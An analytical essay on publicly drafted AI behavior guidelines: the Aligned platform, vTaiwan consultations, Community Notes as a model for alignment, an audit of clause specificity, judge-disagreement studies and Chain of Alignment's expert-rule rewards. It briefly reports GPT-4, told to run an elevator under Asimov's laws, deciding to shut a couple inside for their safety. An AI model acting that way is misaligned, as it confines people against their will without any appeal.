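Aligned also leaves out three stages of the longer process, each of which can affect how specific the text is. The first is the lesson about the issue. Someone who has never considered how a chatbot might handle a medical emergency is more likely to propose that it should be safe than to say what it should ask. But a lesson may not be enough. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on principles from about 1,000 Americans, had problems with its data in a pilot despite several attempts to educate participants. The researchers then screened out people who had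 not read about generative AI or discussed it with family and friends. An open platform could do the same, but it would be less open and would exclude people who are new to AI, even though AI affects them too.

Without expert revision, nobody is responsible for noticing gaps. In the medical policy from Konya and colleagues, doctors noticed that "trusted sources" was undefined and added a ranking of sources. A doctor could propose the same ranking as a guideline on Aligned, but it would need 80% approval, and it got 64% in the final vote of the 2023 process.

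That comparison suggests that the 80% floor could make specific text hard to keep. Applied to the final vote on medical advice, it would have kept the disclaimer that the assistant is not a medical professional (81%) but removed the rule on asking about an emergency (67%), the limit on treatment advice (63%) and the ranking of sources. It would have affected the policy on wars and conflicts less, because every clause there had at least 76% support. People may also rate a guideline helpful without supporting it, or the reverse, so these support figures would not match helpfulness ratings exactly. Still, a high floor for each guideline makes it harder to adopt rules that a solid majority accepts but a sizable minority dislikes, and many rules that settle difficult cases are probably like this.

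The last missing stage is a vote by new participants on the finished text. Aligned uses the same ratings to select guidelines and to measure their support, so it doesn't correct for guidelines that got in because they happened to draw favorable raters. A vote on the whole document would also give people a reason to read the guidelines together. If the same people rate a guideline to ask about an emergency first and another to answer the user's question first, and 80% approve each, then at least 60% approve both. Both can enter the constitution, which then gives no usable instruction for the chest message.

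Later projects keep the continuous design but change other parts of it. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a process for continually developing a constitution, based on political theory, participatory design and citizen science. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How It Works* describes another platform, where a community enters its principles, polls its members, generates a constitution, and then tries out an AI that follows it. Trying out the AI could help with vague wording. Someone who approved a guideline about handling symptoms responsibly can type in the chest message, see several paragraphs on muscle tension, and propose more precise wording.

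### Bridging the Recursive Public

The team from vTaiwan and Chatham House also let participants submit and rate statements, but it used Polis and followed the online voting with in-person meetings. It ran separate Polis conversations for an international group and for people in Taiwan, and hoped to build infrastructure for comparing the results of such processes across different publics.

The team presented early results at the September 2023 event hosted by OpenAI. Asked what should be on the agenda, participants in the international group largely agreed that people from different sectors should take part in talks on global AI regulation. They were much more divided over the pursuit of superintelligence and whether to focus on existential risk. In Taiwan, participants split sharply over a statement about a comedian using ChatGPT to write jokes about LGBTQ groups.

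The team then held a face-to-face consultation in Taiwan, whose participants included Indigenous people, new immigrants and officials from agencies that deal with AI. OpenAI later reported that roundtable participants in this project and in Deliberation at Scale were clearly interested in using AI to improve democratic processes, but cautious about how much power democratic institutions should give to AI systems and their developers.

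These results are more an agenda for governance than a set of behavior rules, even though OpenAI had limited the grants to questions about model behavior. A developer cannot work out what to change in a model from agreement on who should discuss regulation. The example about jokes does concern model behavior, and people disagreed on it. The team picked these examples for a short talk, so we cannot infer from them how common the pattern was. They are consistent with the worry that people agree more easily on procedures and general aims than on what an AI should do with a particular request.

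Such disagreement is useful to a project that meant to set an agenda. A developer who sees that people in Taiwan disagree about the comedian's request knows the case needs further discussion, and might not have learned this from a list of principles everyone accepts.

### Community Notes as a model for alignment

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, supports using the approach behind Aligned much more widely. In *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down*, Tang (2025) argues that Community Notes is a better model for alignment than leaving it to AI companies, because citizens would decide what "aligned" means.

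The case for letting participants propose and rate guidelines directly is mainly a claim about who should have authority, and it can be right even if the ranking algorithm has flaws. Community Notes shows that a company can let outsiders' ratings determine what appears on its platform, and contributors became less polarized after X introduced the bridging algorithm. But companies keep some control. On Aligned, participants wrote and rated the guidelines, while Energize AI set the thresholds and chose how an AI would reword the proposals. According to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, X opened Community Notes to automated note writers in 2025, so citizens are no longer the only authors.

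A method for checking posts also may not work as well for writing norms. One reason is how it handles disagreement. R Street Institute explains that Community Notes can hold back a note that most raters like if the support comes mainly from one political side. The note stays in a category for notes that need more ratings, in case people with other views come to support it. X can wait because a post can stay up without a note, but an assistant that receives the chest message has to reply in some way. If no guideline on emergencies passes, the assistant follows the developer's default rather than a rule the citizens chose.

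A Community Note is written about a single post, which its raters can see, whereas people rating a guideline have to imagine the cases it would apply to. Asking people to rate possible replies to a particular message would be closer to Community Notes.

Facts and norms also differ in what can settle a dispute. Two people with opposite politics may both accept a note because it links to an official record. A link can show them how often chest pain turns out to be a heart attack, but not how far an assistant should override the question a user asked. The split over the comedian's jokes in Taiwan was a dispute about norms. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that covers community governance of AI, reports that experiments of this type had difficulty aggregating opinions on polarizing issues and also ran into shifting public opinion and bias in who takes part.

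This evidence is indirect because it does not come from running the same algorithm on both notes and norms. Tang's proposal could also still work for questions where people mostly share values but disagree about facts, such as which medical sources are reliable.

### What became of Aligned

OpenAI said in January 2024 that it would run pilots to incorporate the grant prototypes into steering its models. In April, Teddy Lee of OpenAI said the company was incorporating a number of them into its development and deployment processes. Lee's talk, in OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024), described five of the ten projects as examples. Aligned was not one of them, but this is only weak evidence that OpenAI passed it over. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concludes that major AI companies have explored democratic governance of alignment but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted it.

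Energize AI moved on to other products. In March 2024 Shaotran presented Spark, an assistant that handles email and schedules meetings, according to IQ.wiki. By early 2025 The Almanac, a local news outlet in the Palo Alto area, described Energize AI as a scheduling assistance company. The Daily Dot's *He’s working on Elon Musk’s ‘plutocratic coup.’* reported that Shaotran had by then joined the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's project within the US government. The selection code remains public in OpenAI's repository for the grant program, so another team could rerun it with a higher minimum number of ratings or a lower minimum approval level.

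## Testing whether a clause is specific enough to guide an AI's behavior

Konya and colleagues set two goals for a policy. It should be representative, meaning that it reflects informed public consensus, and high in quality, meaning that it is clear, unambiguous and consistent with expert knowledge. Approval ratings like those on Aligned measure only the first. They say the 2023 process produced readable guidelines rather than the "tighter" language that direct implementation often needs. They had no objective measure of quality, but they suggest getting one by having people apply a policy to various cases and comparing their interpretations.

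An audit can build on that suggestion, starting with questions that one person can answer alone:

1. Would anyone defend the opposite?
2. Does the text define its key terms?
3. Do independent readers, or different AI models, agree on which answers comply?
4. Is it clear which instruction gives way when two conflict?
5. Does the clause still give sensible results in unusual cases?

Four clauses from the 2023 policies make good test material:

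- **Fatal conditions** (medical advice, 72% support). The assistant should not "diagnose fatal conditions or suggest a user may be dying". The exception is an emergency in which it urges the user to call for help because their life may be at risk.
- **Imitation news** (wars and conflicts, 91%). The assistant should not generate content about conflicts that mimics the appearance of credible news, evidence, analysis or statements by world leaders.
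- **Journals over companies** (vaccines, 77%). When information from a pharmaceutical company contradicts medical journals, the assistant should prioritize the journals.
- **Regular updates** (all three policies). People should keep the policy up to date. The 85% average support that OpenAI reports combines 74% for medical advice, 92% for wars and 88% for vaccines.

### Would anyone defend the opposite?

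The auditor writes down the opposite of the clause and looks for reasonable people who would want it. If there are none, the clause probably doesn't settle a dispute.

The clause on updates fails this test. Hardly anyone thinks an AI policy should never change, and no answer from the assistant could break the clause, because it applies only to the people who maintain the policy. It could still guide those people. The version in the policy on wars also calls for prompt and transparent notice of changes, so a developer who quietly edited the policy would break it. A fixed review date would make the other two versions checkable too.

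The clause on fatal conditions has real opponents, since someone with alarming symptoms may want a frank answer so that they can put their affairs in order. Novelists and media literacy teachers have ordinary reasons to want a convincing fake bulletin about a real war, though few people would defend such bulletins in general. A reader might reasonably trust a manufacturer's current, regulator-approved product information over a ten-year-old journal article, even though preferring companies to journals sounds odd as a general rule.

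Failing this check is a reason to look at a clause more closely, not to delete it. For example, the medical policy requires an assistant to give a suicidal user the number of a crisis line. Almost nobody objects to this, but an assistant might not do it without the instruction.

### Are the key terms defined?

An auditor can underline every word that a grader would have to interpret. "Fatal" is one such word in the clause on fatal conditions. Pneumonia and diabetes kill many people, but most patients recover from pneumonia, and most people with diabetes live with it for decades. If every disease that can kill counts as fatal, the assistant can say very little about chest pain. "Diagnose" is also unclear, because it might cover phrases like "this could be a sign of" or only "you have".

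The wording on imitation news conflicts with other clauses in the same policy, which ask for verified facts, direct quotes and links to sources. An answer that follows those clauses will have the appearance of credible analysis, which the imitation news clause literally prohibits. The drafters must have meant fake material, and the clause's title does mention misinformation, but the instruction itself isn't limited to false or deceptive content.

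The two categories in the vaccine clause overlap, because pharmaceutical companies run many vaccine trials and publish the results in medical journals. "Prioritize" could mean mentioning the journal first, giving it more weight, or leaving out the company's claim.

The vaccine policy is clearer about another term, "trusted sources". It defines the term once, using the ranking that doctors proposed, and two later clauses refer back to that definition. Readers can tell what "trusted" means even if they dislike the ranking.

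### Do independent readers agree?

An auditor could test each clause by choosing about ten requests, including some near the clause's limits, and writing two quite different answers to each. Five readers, working separately, would then mark whether each answer complies with the clause, breaks it, or is impossible to judge. Testing all 38 clauses in the three policies would take 3,800 verdicts. At one minute per verdict and $15 an hour, the readers would cost about $950, compared with the roughly $31,000 spent recruiting participants for the three runs.

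The auditor should count the "impossible to judge" marks separately. Dong and colleagues distinguish a reader's own uncertainty from disagreement between readers. Their 0-to-1 score is 1 both when ten readers all can't tell whether an answer complies and when five are sure it does and five are sure it doesn't. Unsure readers probably need a better definition. Readers who are sure but opposed may want different things from the assistant, and then someone has to make a decision about values.

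Two readers could interpret the clause on fatal conditions differently. One might apply the wording strictly, while the other might consider its purpose, presumably to keep the assistant from frightening people with guesses.

| Request | Answer | By the wording | By the apparent purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's chest has felt tight since breakfast and their left arm aches. They ask if it is stress. | This could be a heart attack, so call an ambulance now. | Complies | Complies |
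| The user pastes a hospital report of pancreatic cancer that has spread, and asks how long people usually live. | A typical survival time, with an explanation of how much it varies. | Breaks the clause | Complies |
| The user's father is in hospice care, has stopped eating and pauses between breaths. They ask what is happening. | These are common signs that death is near. | Complies | Unclear |

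Both readers accept the answer to the chest message. But the clause would also allow an answer that discusses only stress and muscle tension, because it limits what the assistant may say without requiring a warning. The separate rule on asking about emergencies has to require the warning.

With the cancer report, the hospital has already made the diagnosis and there is no emergency, but a truthful survival figure suggests that the user may be dying. Under the strict reading, the assistant must withhold what the user's own doctor would probably tell them if asked. The message about the father has the opposite problem. He isn't the user, so the wording does not protect him or his child from bad news, although the child may be as frightened as a patient would be.

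Drafters could fix the cancer case by allowing the assistant to explain a diagnosis that a clinician has already made. That would probably be an improvement, but the 72% of participants supported the original clause, and nobody knows how many would support the new one.

### What gives way in a conflict?

The clause on fatal conditions includes an exception, so a reader knows that an emergency takes priority over avoiding alarm. Most of the clauses have no such exception, and none of the three policies includes a general order of priority.

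One clause in the policy on wars forbids the assistant from withholding relevant information about historical conflicts. Another requires it to refuse information on making explosives when someone could use it to hurt people. Both clauses apply when a student asks how resistance fighters built their bombs in the Second World War, so a grader could quote the policy to defend either answering or refusing.

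The vaccine policy has a less obvious conflict. The assistant should present a range of evidence and not claim a definitive answer when there is no medical consensus, but it should favor a journal over a company that contradicts it. If they disagree about a new vaccine, the assistant first has to decide whether a consensus exists, and the policy has no instructions for doing so.

Making clauses more specific can reduce conflicts between them, but it can also leave more cases that no clause covers, so a policy made of narrow clauses needs a default for everything else. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examines what happens when a person or a model uses a list of principles to choose between two responses. If every principle favors the same response, the list determines the choice. If the principles conflict, or if none of them favors either response, the chooser has to use discretion.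 *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), which discusses this work, reports that these last two situations account for a large share of the examples developers use to train models on principles.

Even long, detailed documents have this problem. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) had three leading models, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, label real chatbot conversations using detailed written definitions. The models still disagreed 191 times. In most of the cases the researchers checked by hand, each model had cited a different but real provision of the same document. A human could settle these cases only by adding an assumption from outside the document about how suspicious to be of the user. An auditor should therefore ask readers which clause they relied on, as well as what they decided.

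### Does the clause survive edge cases?

Changing one fact at a time is a simple way to find edge cases. For example, a user might ask the assistant to translate a genuine news report about a war into Spanish. The clause on imitation news, read literally, would prohibit the translation because it would look like credible news, even though the report is genuine.

The clause on journals has a historical counterexample. In 1998 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published a study suggesting a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, which it didn't fully retract until 2010. An assistant following only this clause in 2005 would have had to favor the study over a manufacturer's statement that the vaccine does not cause autism. The policy's ranking of sources gives a better result because it puts medical society guidelines above any single study, but a grader would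 have to read the two clauses together and decide that the ranking takes priority.

Any rule will have some exceptions like these, and people usually handle them sensibly. Courts have a formal way to do so, the absurdity doctrine, which lets them disregard a provision if applying it would produce a result that no reasonable person could endorse (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025, *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*). A developer could give a grading model the same permission, and the translation would then probably pass. The cancer report is harder, because some reasonable people would endorse withholding the survival figure. Such cases matter more to an auditor than absurd ones, which nearly everyone would resolve the same way.

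### Did more specific clauses lose support?

The 2023 votes give a rough test of whether specific wording reduces support. The table divides the 38 clauses into three groups and gives the average support for each, with the number of clauses in brackets. A clause counts as checkable if a reader can tell from the answer whether the assistant did the main thing the clause requires, such as giving a disclaimer, linking to a source or withholding a certain type of content. It counts as needing judgment if it depends mainly on an open-ended quality such as balance, relevance or safety.

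| Policy | Checkable | Needs judgment | Settles no case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 72% (7) | 73% (3) | 74% (1) |
| Wars and conflicts | 86% (10) | 81% (4) | 92% (1) |
| Vaccines | 84% (7) | 77% (4) | 88% (1) |

In two policies, the checkable clauses had more support than the clauses needing judgment, and in the third the two groups had about the same. With so few clauses, chance could account for all of these differences. The grouping is also debatable. In the policy on wars, four of the checkable clauses, including the one on imitation news, contain terms that a stricter auditor would consider too open to interpretation. Moving them to the other group reduces the gap in support from five points to about two.

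The clause on regular updates, the only one that settles no case, scored two to seven points above the average clause in each policy. This is consistent with a small advantage for text that doesn't commit the assistant to anything, but the evidence comes from one idea that the team tested three times.

Support varied much more within the checkable group, from 63% to 95%. Three of the five most popular clauses in all the policies require the assistant to add something to its answers: a statement of its limitations (95%), a suggestion to consult a professional (94%), and links to its sources (92%). These clauses are easy to check but do little to determine the substance of an answer. An assistant could follow all three and still give either of the disputed replies to the chest message. Support was between 63% and 78% for checkable clauses that commit the assistant to one side of a question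 ordinary users care about, such as whether they can get treatment advice or which sources deserve trust. Committing to a side seems to have reduced support more than precision did.

This comparison leaves out proposals that failed earlier. The team built each initial policy from the top-ranked statements, although experts could add details later, as the doctors did with their ranking of sources. If specific statements tended to rank lower in the opening dialogue, most of them never reached the final vote as clauses. The percentages are also comparable only within a row, because different people voted on each policy.

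### How company-written guidelines compare

Documents written by AI companies also contain general principles. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that the specifications of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe qualitative traits for their models as well as safety constraints. A fair comparison therefore sets a publicly drafted clause against the text that a company's staff would otherwise use. Researchers have tested such text in several ways, though none of the studies discussed here included the 2023 clauses.

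The largest test is by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They paired values from a list of more than 3,000 and had language models write over 410,000 requests, each setting two paired values against each other. In one, a user asks for a paragraph telling the company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its computing costs. The researchers then gave three models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec and asked them to judge whether each of 5,000 answers from OpenAI's models complied with it.

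On average, two judges agreed on 72% of the answers. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. The judges flagged about 40% of answers as problematic, and two judges who flagged 40% at random would agree 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

(0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues call a kappa of 0.42 moderate, and found that most disagreements came from different interpretations of the Model Spec, not from carelessness. In one example, an assistant explained how a bank might assess loan applications. One judge faulted the answer for lacking a disclaimer that it wasn't professional financial advice. Another passed it because it was clearly educational.

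The publicly drafted 2023 medical policy requires the assistant always to clarify that it isn't a medical professional. This makes it more specific about disclaimers than the company's text, but it also puts a disclaimer in every answer, even where a user doesn't need one.

Judges can also agree when the text has a gap. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defense, all five OpenAI models declined to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested other ways to stay safe, while others only refused. The Model Spec was clear enough for the judges to find that every answer complied, but it did not distinguish a helpful refusal from an unhelpful one. An auditor should therefore test each request with answers that differ in substance.

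These scenarios were deliberately difficult, so judges would probably agree more often about everyday requests. But He et al. still found many disagreements in ordinary chatbot conversations. They turned the principles in an earlier constitution for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, into 56 rules and had five models judge whether real responses followed each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a few, including a rule that the response should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85%. Requiring unanimity is strict, because five judges who each err independently 13% of the time would disagree in about half of all cases. Even so, the rules with the most disagreement were broad ones, such as a requirement to show caution and conservative judgment, which a public dialogue could easily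 produce.

To measure disagreement more finely, He and colleagues used entropy. If *p*ₖ is the share of judges who give verdict *k*, then:

*D* = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

The score is 0 when all five judges agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two. An auditor could average the score over each clause's test cases and revise the clauses with the highest averages first.

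He and colleagues tried two ways to lower the score, both based on legal practice. In the first, a language model repeatedly rewrites a rule until simulated readers who interpret rules differently agree more. The second leaves the rule alone and tells every judge how to interpret it, for example narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. Both made verdicts more consistent, but consistent verdicts can still be bad. If every judge had to interpret the clause on fatal conditions narrowly, they would all agree to withhold the survival figure from the cancer patient.

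The judges in that study were open models of modest size, far behind the best current ones, but *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), which included newer models, found a similar level of disagreement. Language models in the 2026 study picked the better of two responses using short principles that other models had inferred from people's choices. When two models agreed that a principle applied, they picked the same response 72% of the time. An improved method produced principles that were less ambiguous but more complex. These raised this agreement only to 73%, and the models agreed slightly less often on whether a principle applied.

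When a model was given the same principles twice, its judgments matched only about 81% of the time. Some of the apparent difference in interpretation between models is therefore inconsistency within each model. An auditor who uses AI judges should run each one several times before attributing their disagreements to the text.

Wording can matter for reasons other than ambiguity. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a model choose between pairs of responses using 185 principles, and compared its choices with people's preferences in 1,800 conversations. Principles that described good behavior in positive terms matched people's preferences better than prohibitions or principles about character traits. However, a model trained on a set of principles followed the prohibitions well and struggled with the positive ones. The clauses on fatal conditions and imitation news are both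 prohibitions, so a trained model might follow them fairly reliably, whether or not that is desirable. *C3AI* also suggests that long lists of principles are repetitive, since a selection of 15 out of 58 maintained strong safety performance.

### Rules or judgment

Specificity is arguably the wrong standard. A capable model can work out how a general principle applies to a particular situation, but a precise rule fails when its author did not foresee the facts. A model told to be honest and considerate would probably treat the cancer patient better than one that followed the clause on fatal conditions to the letter. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude largely takes this view. It mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases.

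Kyrychenko and colleagues cite earlier research in which a few general principles about the good of humanity were enough to train a relatively harmless assistant, although specific principles gave finer control over its behavior. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to keep general principles. It compared the reasons people gave for preferring one response over another with what people said when asked in advance how AI should behave. The reasons for particular choices were mostly about getting a direct and helpful answer. Safety and fairness came up much more in the general statements, because a serious harm may never appear in the conversations a person happens to judge, and a guideline built only from specific cases could miss it.

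General text can also be clear. Bell and colleagues evaluate a constitution using criteria that include generality and clarity, which they take from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller. The medical policy's disclaimer meets both, since it applies to every medical answer and anyone can check for it.

The main reply is that when a principle leaves a question open, the answer depends on the model, which its developer shaped. Zhang and colleagues found that models from different companies resolved the same value conflicts differently. Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility and Gemini models tended to prioritize emotional depth, while OpenAI's models and Grok favored efficiency. If all of these companies adopted one general principle that the public had approved, their assistants would still behave differently in ways the public had not voted on.

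Better models solve only part of this problem. They will probably infer what drafters meant more accurately, and might recognize without extra text that a clause about alarming guesses shouldn't apply to a hospital's diagnosis. But the two readers of the chest message disagree about how far an assistant should override the question a user asked. A model could understand both readers perfectly and still have to choose between them. Even if every model made the same choice, their agreement might only reflect similar training.

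Courts also interpret general language, and legislators sometimes adopt it on purpose. He and colleagues note that ambiguous drafting can help build consensus, because each side can expect its own interpretation to prevail. They accept that broad standards adapt better to unforeseen situations. But they are concerned that AI training has nothing comparable to the safeguards that law places on interpreters' discretion, such as appeals, precedent and a public record of what legislators intended. To illustrate the risk, they asked GPT-4, an older model, to run an elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, including the law that a robot may not let a human come to harm. When told of a deadly epidemic and a lockdown, GPT-4 decided to shut a couple in the elevator for their own safety. A current model might well do better, but the couple would still have no way to appeal its decision.

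Specific rules also give power to someone, and in 2023 they gave it to doctors and facilitators whom the public had not chosen. But participants could read the doctors' ranking of sources before it applied to anyone, and more than a third did not support it. By contrast, a model's judgment appears one answer at a time, in conversations that other people rarely see.

Specificity therefore matters most where reasonable people want different answers and a wrong answer could do serious harm. Elsewhere, a general principle and a capable model may be enough. By this standard, the update clause can stay vague because it doesn't affect the answer any user gets. The clause on fatal conditions needs at least one more sentence, on what the assistant may tell people who already know their diagnosis. The public has not yet said what that sentence should be.

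## Adding rules and cases beneath broad public agreement

General guidelines need more detailed rules, and most members of the public don't have the expertise to write all of them. In *Chain of Alignment*, a 2024 study of mental-health questions, Konya and colleagues have the public approve objectives and experts write rules that they predict will achieve those objectives. A language model then grades an assistant's responses against the rules. The Case Law for AI Policy team instead supplements general principles with judged examples.

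### Wants and predictions

Konya and colleagues argue that a vote on a rule mixes what the voter wants with what the voter expects the rule to do, which they call normative-empirical conflation. In their example, Alice, a member of the public, rates responses to a user in a health crisis. She wants the user to survive, so she prefers the response she thinks gives the best odds. But Alice isn't a doctor and may well choose the wrong one. If she does, a developer who trains a model on her choice builds in her medical mistake along with her goal.

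In simplified form, a person's support for an action is:

support = Σⱼ *v*ⱼ *q*ⱼ

Here *v*ⱼ is how much the person cares about objective *j*, and *q*ⱼ is how much they expect the action to raise or lower the chance of achieving it. Suppose three participants vote on a rule requiring the assistant to ask about an emergency before answering the message about the tight chest. The two objectives are that the user gets emergency care in time and that the user gets a direct answer. The figures are invented.

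| Participant | Weight on care | Weight on answer | Predicted effect on care | Predicted effect on answer | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | +0.10 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | +0.02 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| C | 1 | 1.5 | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.05 |

A, B and C would all approve both objectives. A and B want the same things, but B expects most users to ignore the question. A cardiologist with good data could change B's mind. C makes the same predictions as A but still opposes the rule, because C cares more about a direct answer.

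Konya and colleagues propose asking the public only about objectives and taking predictions from the best available source, which for now means experts. This addresses B's mistake, but it addresses C's objection only if the process also measures how much people care about each objective relative to the others.

People don't judge actions only by their results, which is why the team's objectives also include values such as compassion.

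### What the public approved

The team ran the process separately for informational, non-urgent and high-risk mental-health questions. For each domain it recruited about 600 members of the US public and worked with seven mental-health experts. GPT-4 drafted objectives from statements with estimated bridging agreement above roughly 50%. The experts then revised the draft in a one- to two-hour workshop, and about 300 people voted on the result. The team kept objectives with more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every segment, thresholds it calls somewhat arbitrary. Each final set had five to seven good outcomes, as many bad outcomes to avoid, and as many values.

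Support for these sets was also broad, at 96% to 98% overall, with bridging support of 92% to 96%. The segments included opinion about AI, so at least 92% of the people who worried about AI supported each set. Correcting for the sample's optimism about AI therefore could not bring support below 92%.

Konya and colleagues contrast these figures with 76% support for a mental-health policy from the 2023 process, but the paper they cite contains no such policy. They tested that process on medical advice, wars and vaccines, and the medical policy had 75% support. The 76% figure probably comes from one of its clauses, on helping users in a mental-health crisis. If so, they are comparing support for a whole set of objectives with support for a single clause. With the 75% figure, the gap would still be about 20 points, but the two exercises differ so much that this is weak evidence that separating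 wants from predictions raised support.

### From objectives to rules

The experts produced rules in two ways. They explained why example responses met or didn't meet the objectives, and GPT-4 turned the explanations into rules. They also rated responses to relevant requests and then wrote rules they thought the model should follow. After merging and editing, each domain had 9 to 27 rules. The table gives three of the published pairs, slightly reworded.

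| Domain | Objective | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Non-urgent | The user does not come away with clinically false beliefs about mental health | Do not promise that a recommendation will relieve symptoms |
| High-risk | The user avoids impulsive actions | Avoid offering unsolicited advice on personal decisions, such as telling the user to break up with a partner |
| High-risk | Compassion: the assistant shows care for the user's well-being and emotional state | Acknowledge distress right away, every time |

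The rules are much easier to check than the objectives. Konya and colleagues say the rules were generally clear, though they did not test this rigorously.

Several experts then judged whether each rule would raise, lower or not affect the chance of achieving each objective. A rule's alignment with an objective is the share of experts who answered "raise" minus the share who answered "lower". The team averaged these figures over all the objectives in the domain. The averages ran from 0.13 to 0.65, with a mean of 0.35.

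A rule can have a low average score even when the experts agree. If all of them expect it to help with three of 18 objectives and make no difference to the rest, it scores 3/18, or about 0.17, even though it might be essential for those three.

### The reward

GPT-4o's ratings of a response run from −1 for breaking a rule to 1 for following it, and the reward is their weighted average:

reward = Σᵣ *w*ᵣ *s*ᵣ / Σᵣ *w*ᵣ

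Here *s*ᵣ is the rating on rule *r*, and the weight *w*ᵣ is the rule's average alignment with the objectives. Suppose a response fully follows a rule with a weight of 0.5, but partly breaks a rule with a weight of 0.3 and gets −0.5 for it:

(0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × (−0.5)) / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.35 / 0.8 ≈ 0.44

Because the reward is an average, following some rules makes up for breaking others. With ten equally weighted rules, a response that follows nine and completely breaks the tenth scores 0.8. That is reasonable if the tenth rule concerns tone, but not if it covers what to do when a user is about to harm themselves. A developer could avoid this by rejecting every response that breaks certain rules, whatever its average. Konya and colleagues acknowledge the related weakness that the formula treats each rule's effects as independent, and they suggest learning how rules interact from a larger set of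 expert ratings.

### How well the reward matches expert judgment

Mental-health experts rated 65 responses by how well each fit the objectives for its domain. The reward correlated with the experts' average ratings at 0.841. It also separated the responses that experts rated positively from those they rated negatively with an AUC of 0.964, which means that a randomly chosen positively rated response gets a higher reward than a randomly chosen negatively rated one about 96% of the time.

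The sample is small, but if the responses are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.75 to 0.90. A model with a list of rules can therefore come close to the experts' overall verdict, at least on a varied set of responses. Developers often need a reward for choosing between two careful responses to the same difficult request, which is harder than telling good responses from bad ones.

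Konya and colleagues do not state whether the experts who rated the 65 responses also wrote the rules. If they did, part of the correlation reflects experts agreeing with themselves. The experts who wrote the rules had rated responses first, so the rules may describe their own habits of judgment. Ratings from therapists with different training would be a better test.

The experts' ratings are themselves predictions. Nobody checked whether users who received high-scoring responses went on to act less impulsively or understand their condition better. If many therapists share a mistaken belief, the rules and the ratings could both reflect it and still agree.

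Two further checks suggest that the experts' predictions about individual rules added little to the reward:

- **Equal weights.** When the team gave every rule the same weight, the correlation fell only to 0.833, a difference that could easily be chance. All the weights were positive, so ignoring them did not change the direction in which any rule counted.
- **Useful rules.** The team measured how closely each rule's contribution to the reward tracked the ratings of the responses. In the high-risk domain, the experts' predictions of which rules would help had essentially no correlation with this measure (0.006). In the other two domains the correlations were 0.42 and 0.28. No domain had more than 27 rules, so each figure could be off by about 0.4 in either direction.

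The experts' personal support for a rule was an even worse guide, with an average correlation of −0.17. This fits the team's view that liking a rule is different from predicting its effects, but the correlation is also consistent with no relationship.

The team also tested whether a model could make the experts' predictions. GPT-4 matched individual experts' judgments about rules and objectives roughly as well as another expert did, though not as well as the majority view of several experts. Newer models would probably do better. But the test measures agreement with experts, so it can't show that a model predicts outcomes for users better than experts do.

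### Disputed choices pass to the experts

Most of the published objectives would fail the audit's test of whether anyone would defend the opposite. Hardly anybody wants a distressed user to act impulsively or come away with harmful stereotypes. Near-unanimous support for such objectives is unsurprising, and they leave open most of what the assistant should do.

Under the rule on personal decisions, for example, the assistant should avoid unsolicited advice. Suppose a user describes a partner who reads their messages and has twice locked them out of the house, but asks only for help with sleeping. The assistant should then not advise the user about leaving. Some people would call this respectful, while others would think the assistant had ignored the real problem. Both groups could support the objective that the user avoids impulsive actions. The experts chose between these two views when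 they wrote the rule, which the public never voted on.

Experts may be right about this case. Telling someone to leave a controlling partner can put them in danger, and a therapist is more likely than the average voter to know that. That knowledge is a reason to trust the therapist's prediction, but it doesn't determine how the assistant should balance the user's safety against their wish to discuss only sleep.

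Teddy Lee of OpenAI made the same distinction in April 2024, saying that mental-health experts may know best how to encourage a behavior but are not clearly the right people to decide which behavior to encourage. Lee's example was whether an assistant should urge a user to find a human professional or keep talking with them. The public could write an objective about this, but it would probably get much less than 96% support, and a process that keeps only objectives with large majorities might drop it.

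### When objectives conflict

The objectives for non-urgent questions include helping the user feel validated and hopeful, and avoiding clinically inaccurate beliefs. These conflict if a user writes that they feel hopeful because they have finally understood that depression is just a lack of willpower. Agreeing would keep the user hopeful but leave the false belief in place.

To see how the reward handles this, suppose only two rules apply. The experts expect a rule to praise the user's strengths to help fully with validation (1) and not to affect accuracy (0), so its average is 0.5. They expect a rule to correct false claims to hurt validation somewhat (−0.5) and to help fully with accuracy (1), so its average is 0.25. A response that praises the user and leaves the claim uncorrected scores:

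(0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1)) / (0.5 + 0.25) ≈ 0.33

If accuracy counted three times as much as validation, the weights of the two rules would be 0.25 and 0.625, and the same response would score −0.43. So whether the reward encourages or discourages this response depends on how much each objective counts. A response that praised the user's effort and gently corrected the claim could score 1 with either set of weights, but in some other conflicts no response can satisfy every rule.

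The published reward gives all the objectives equal weight. Konya and colleagues justify this by citing near-total public support for each one. But support and importance can differ, as the peacebuilders' rankings of their own statements showed.

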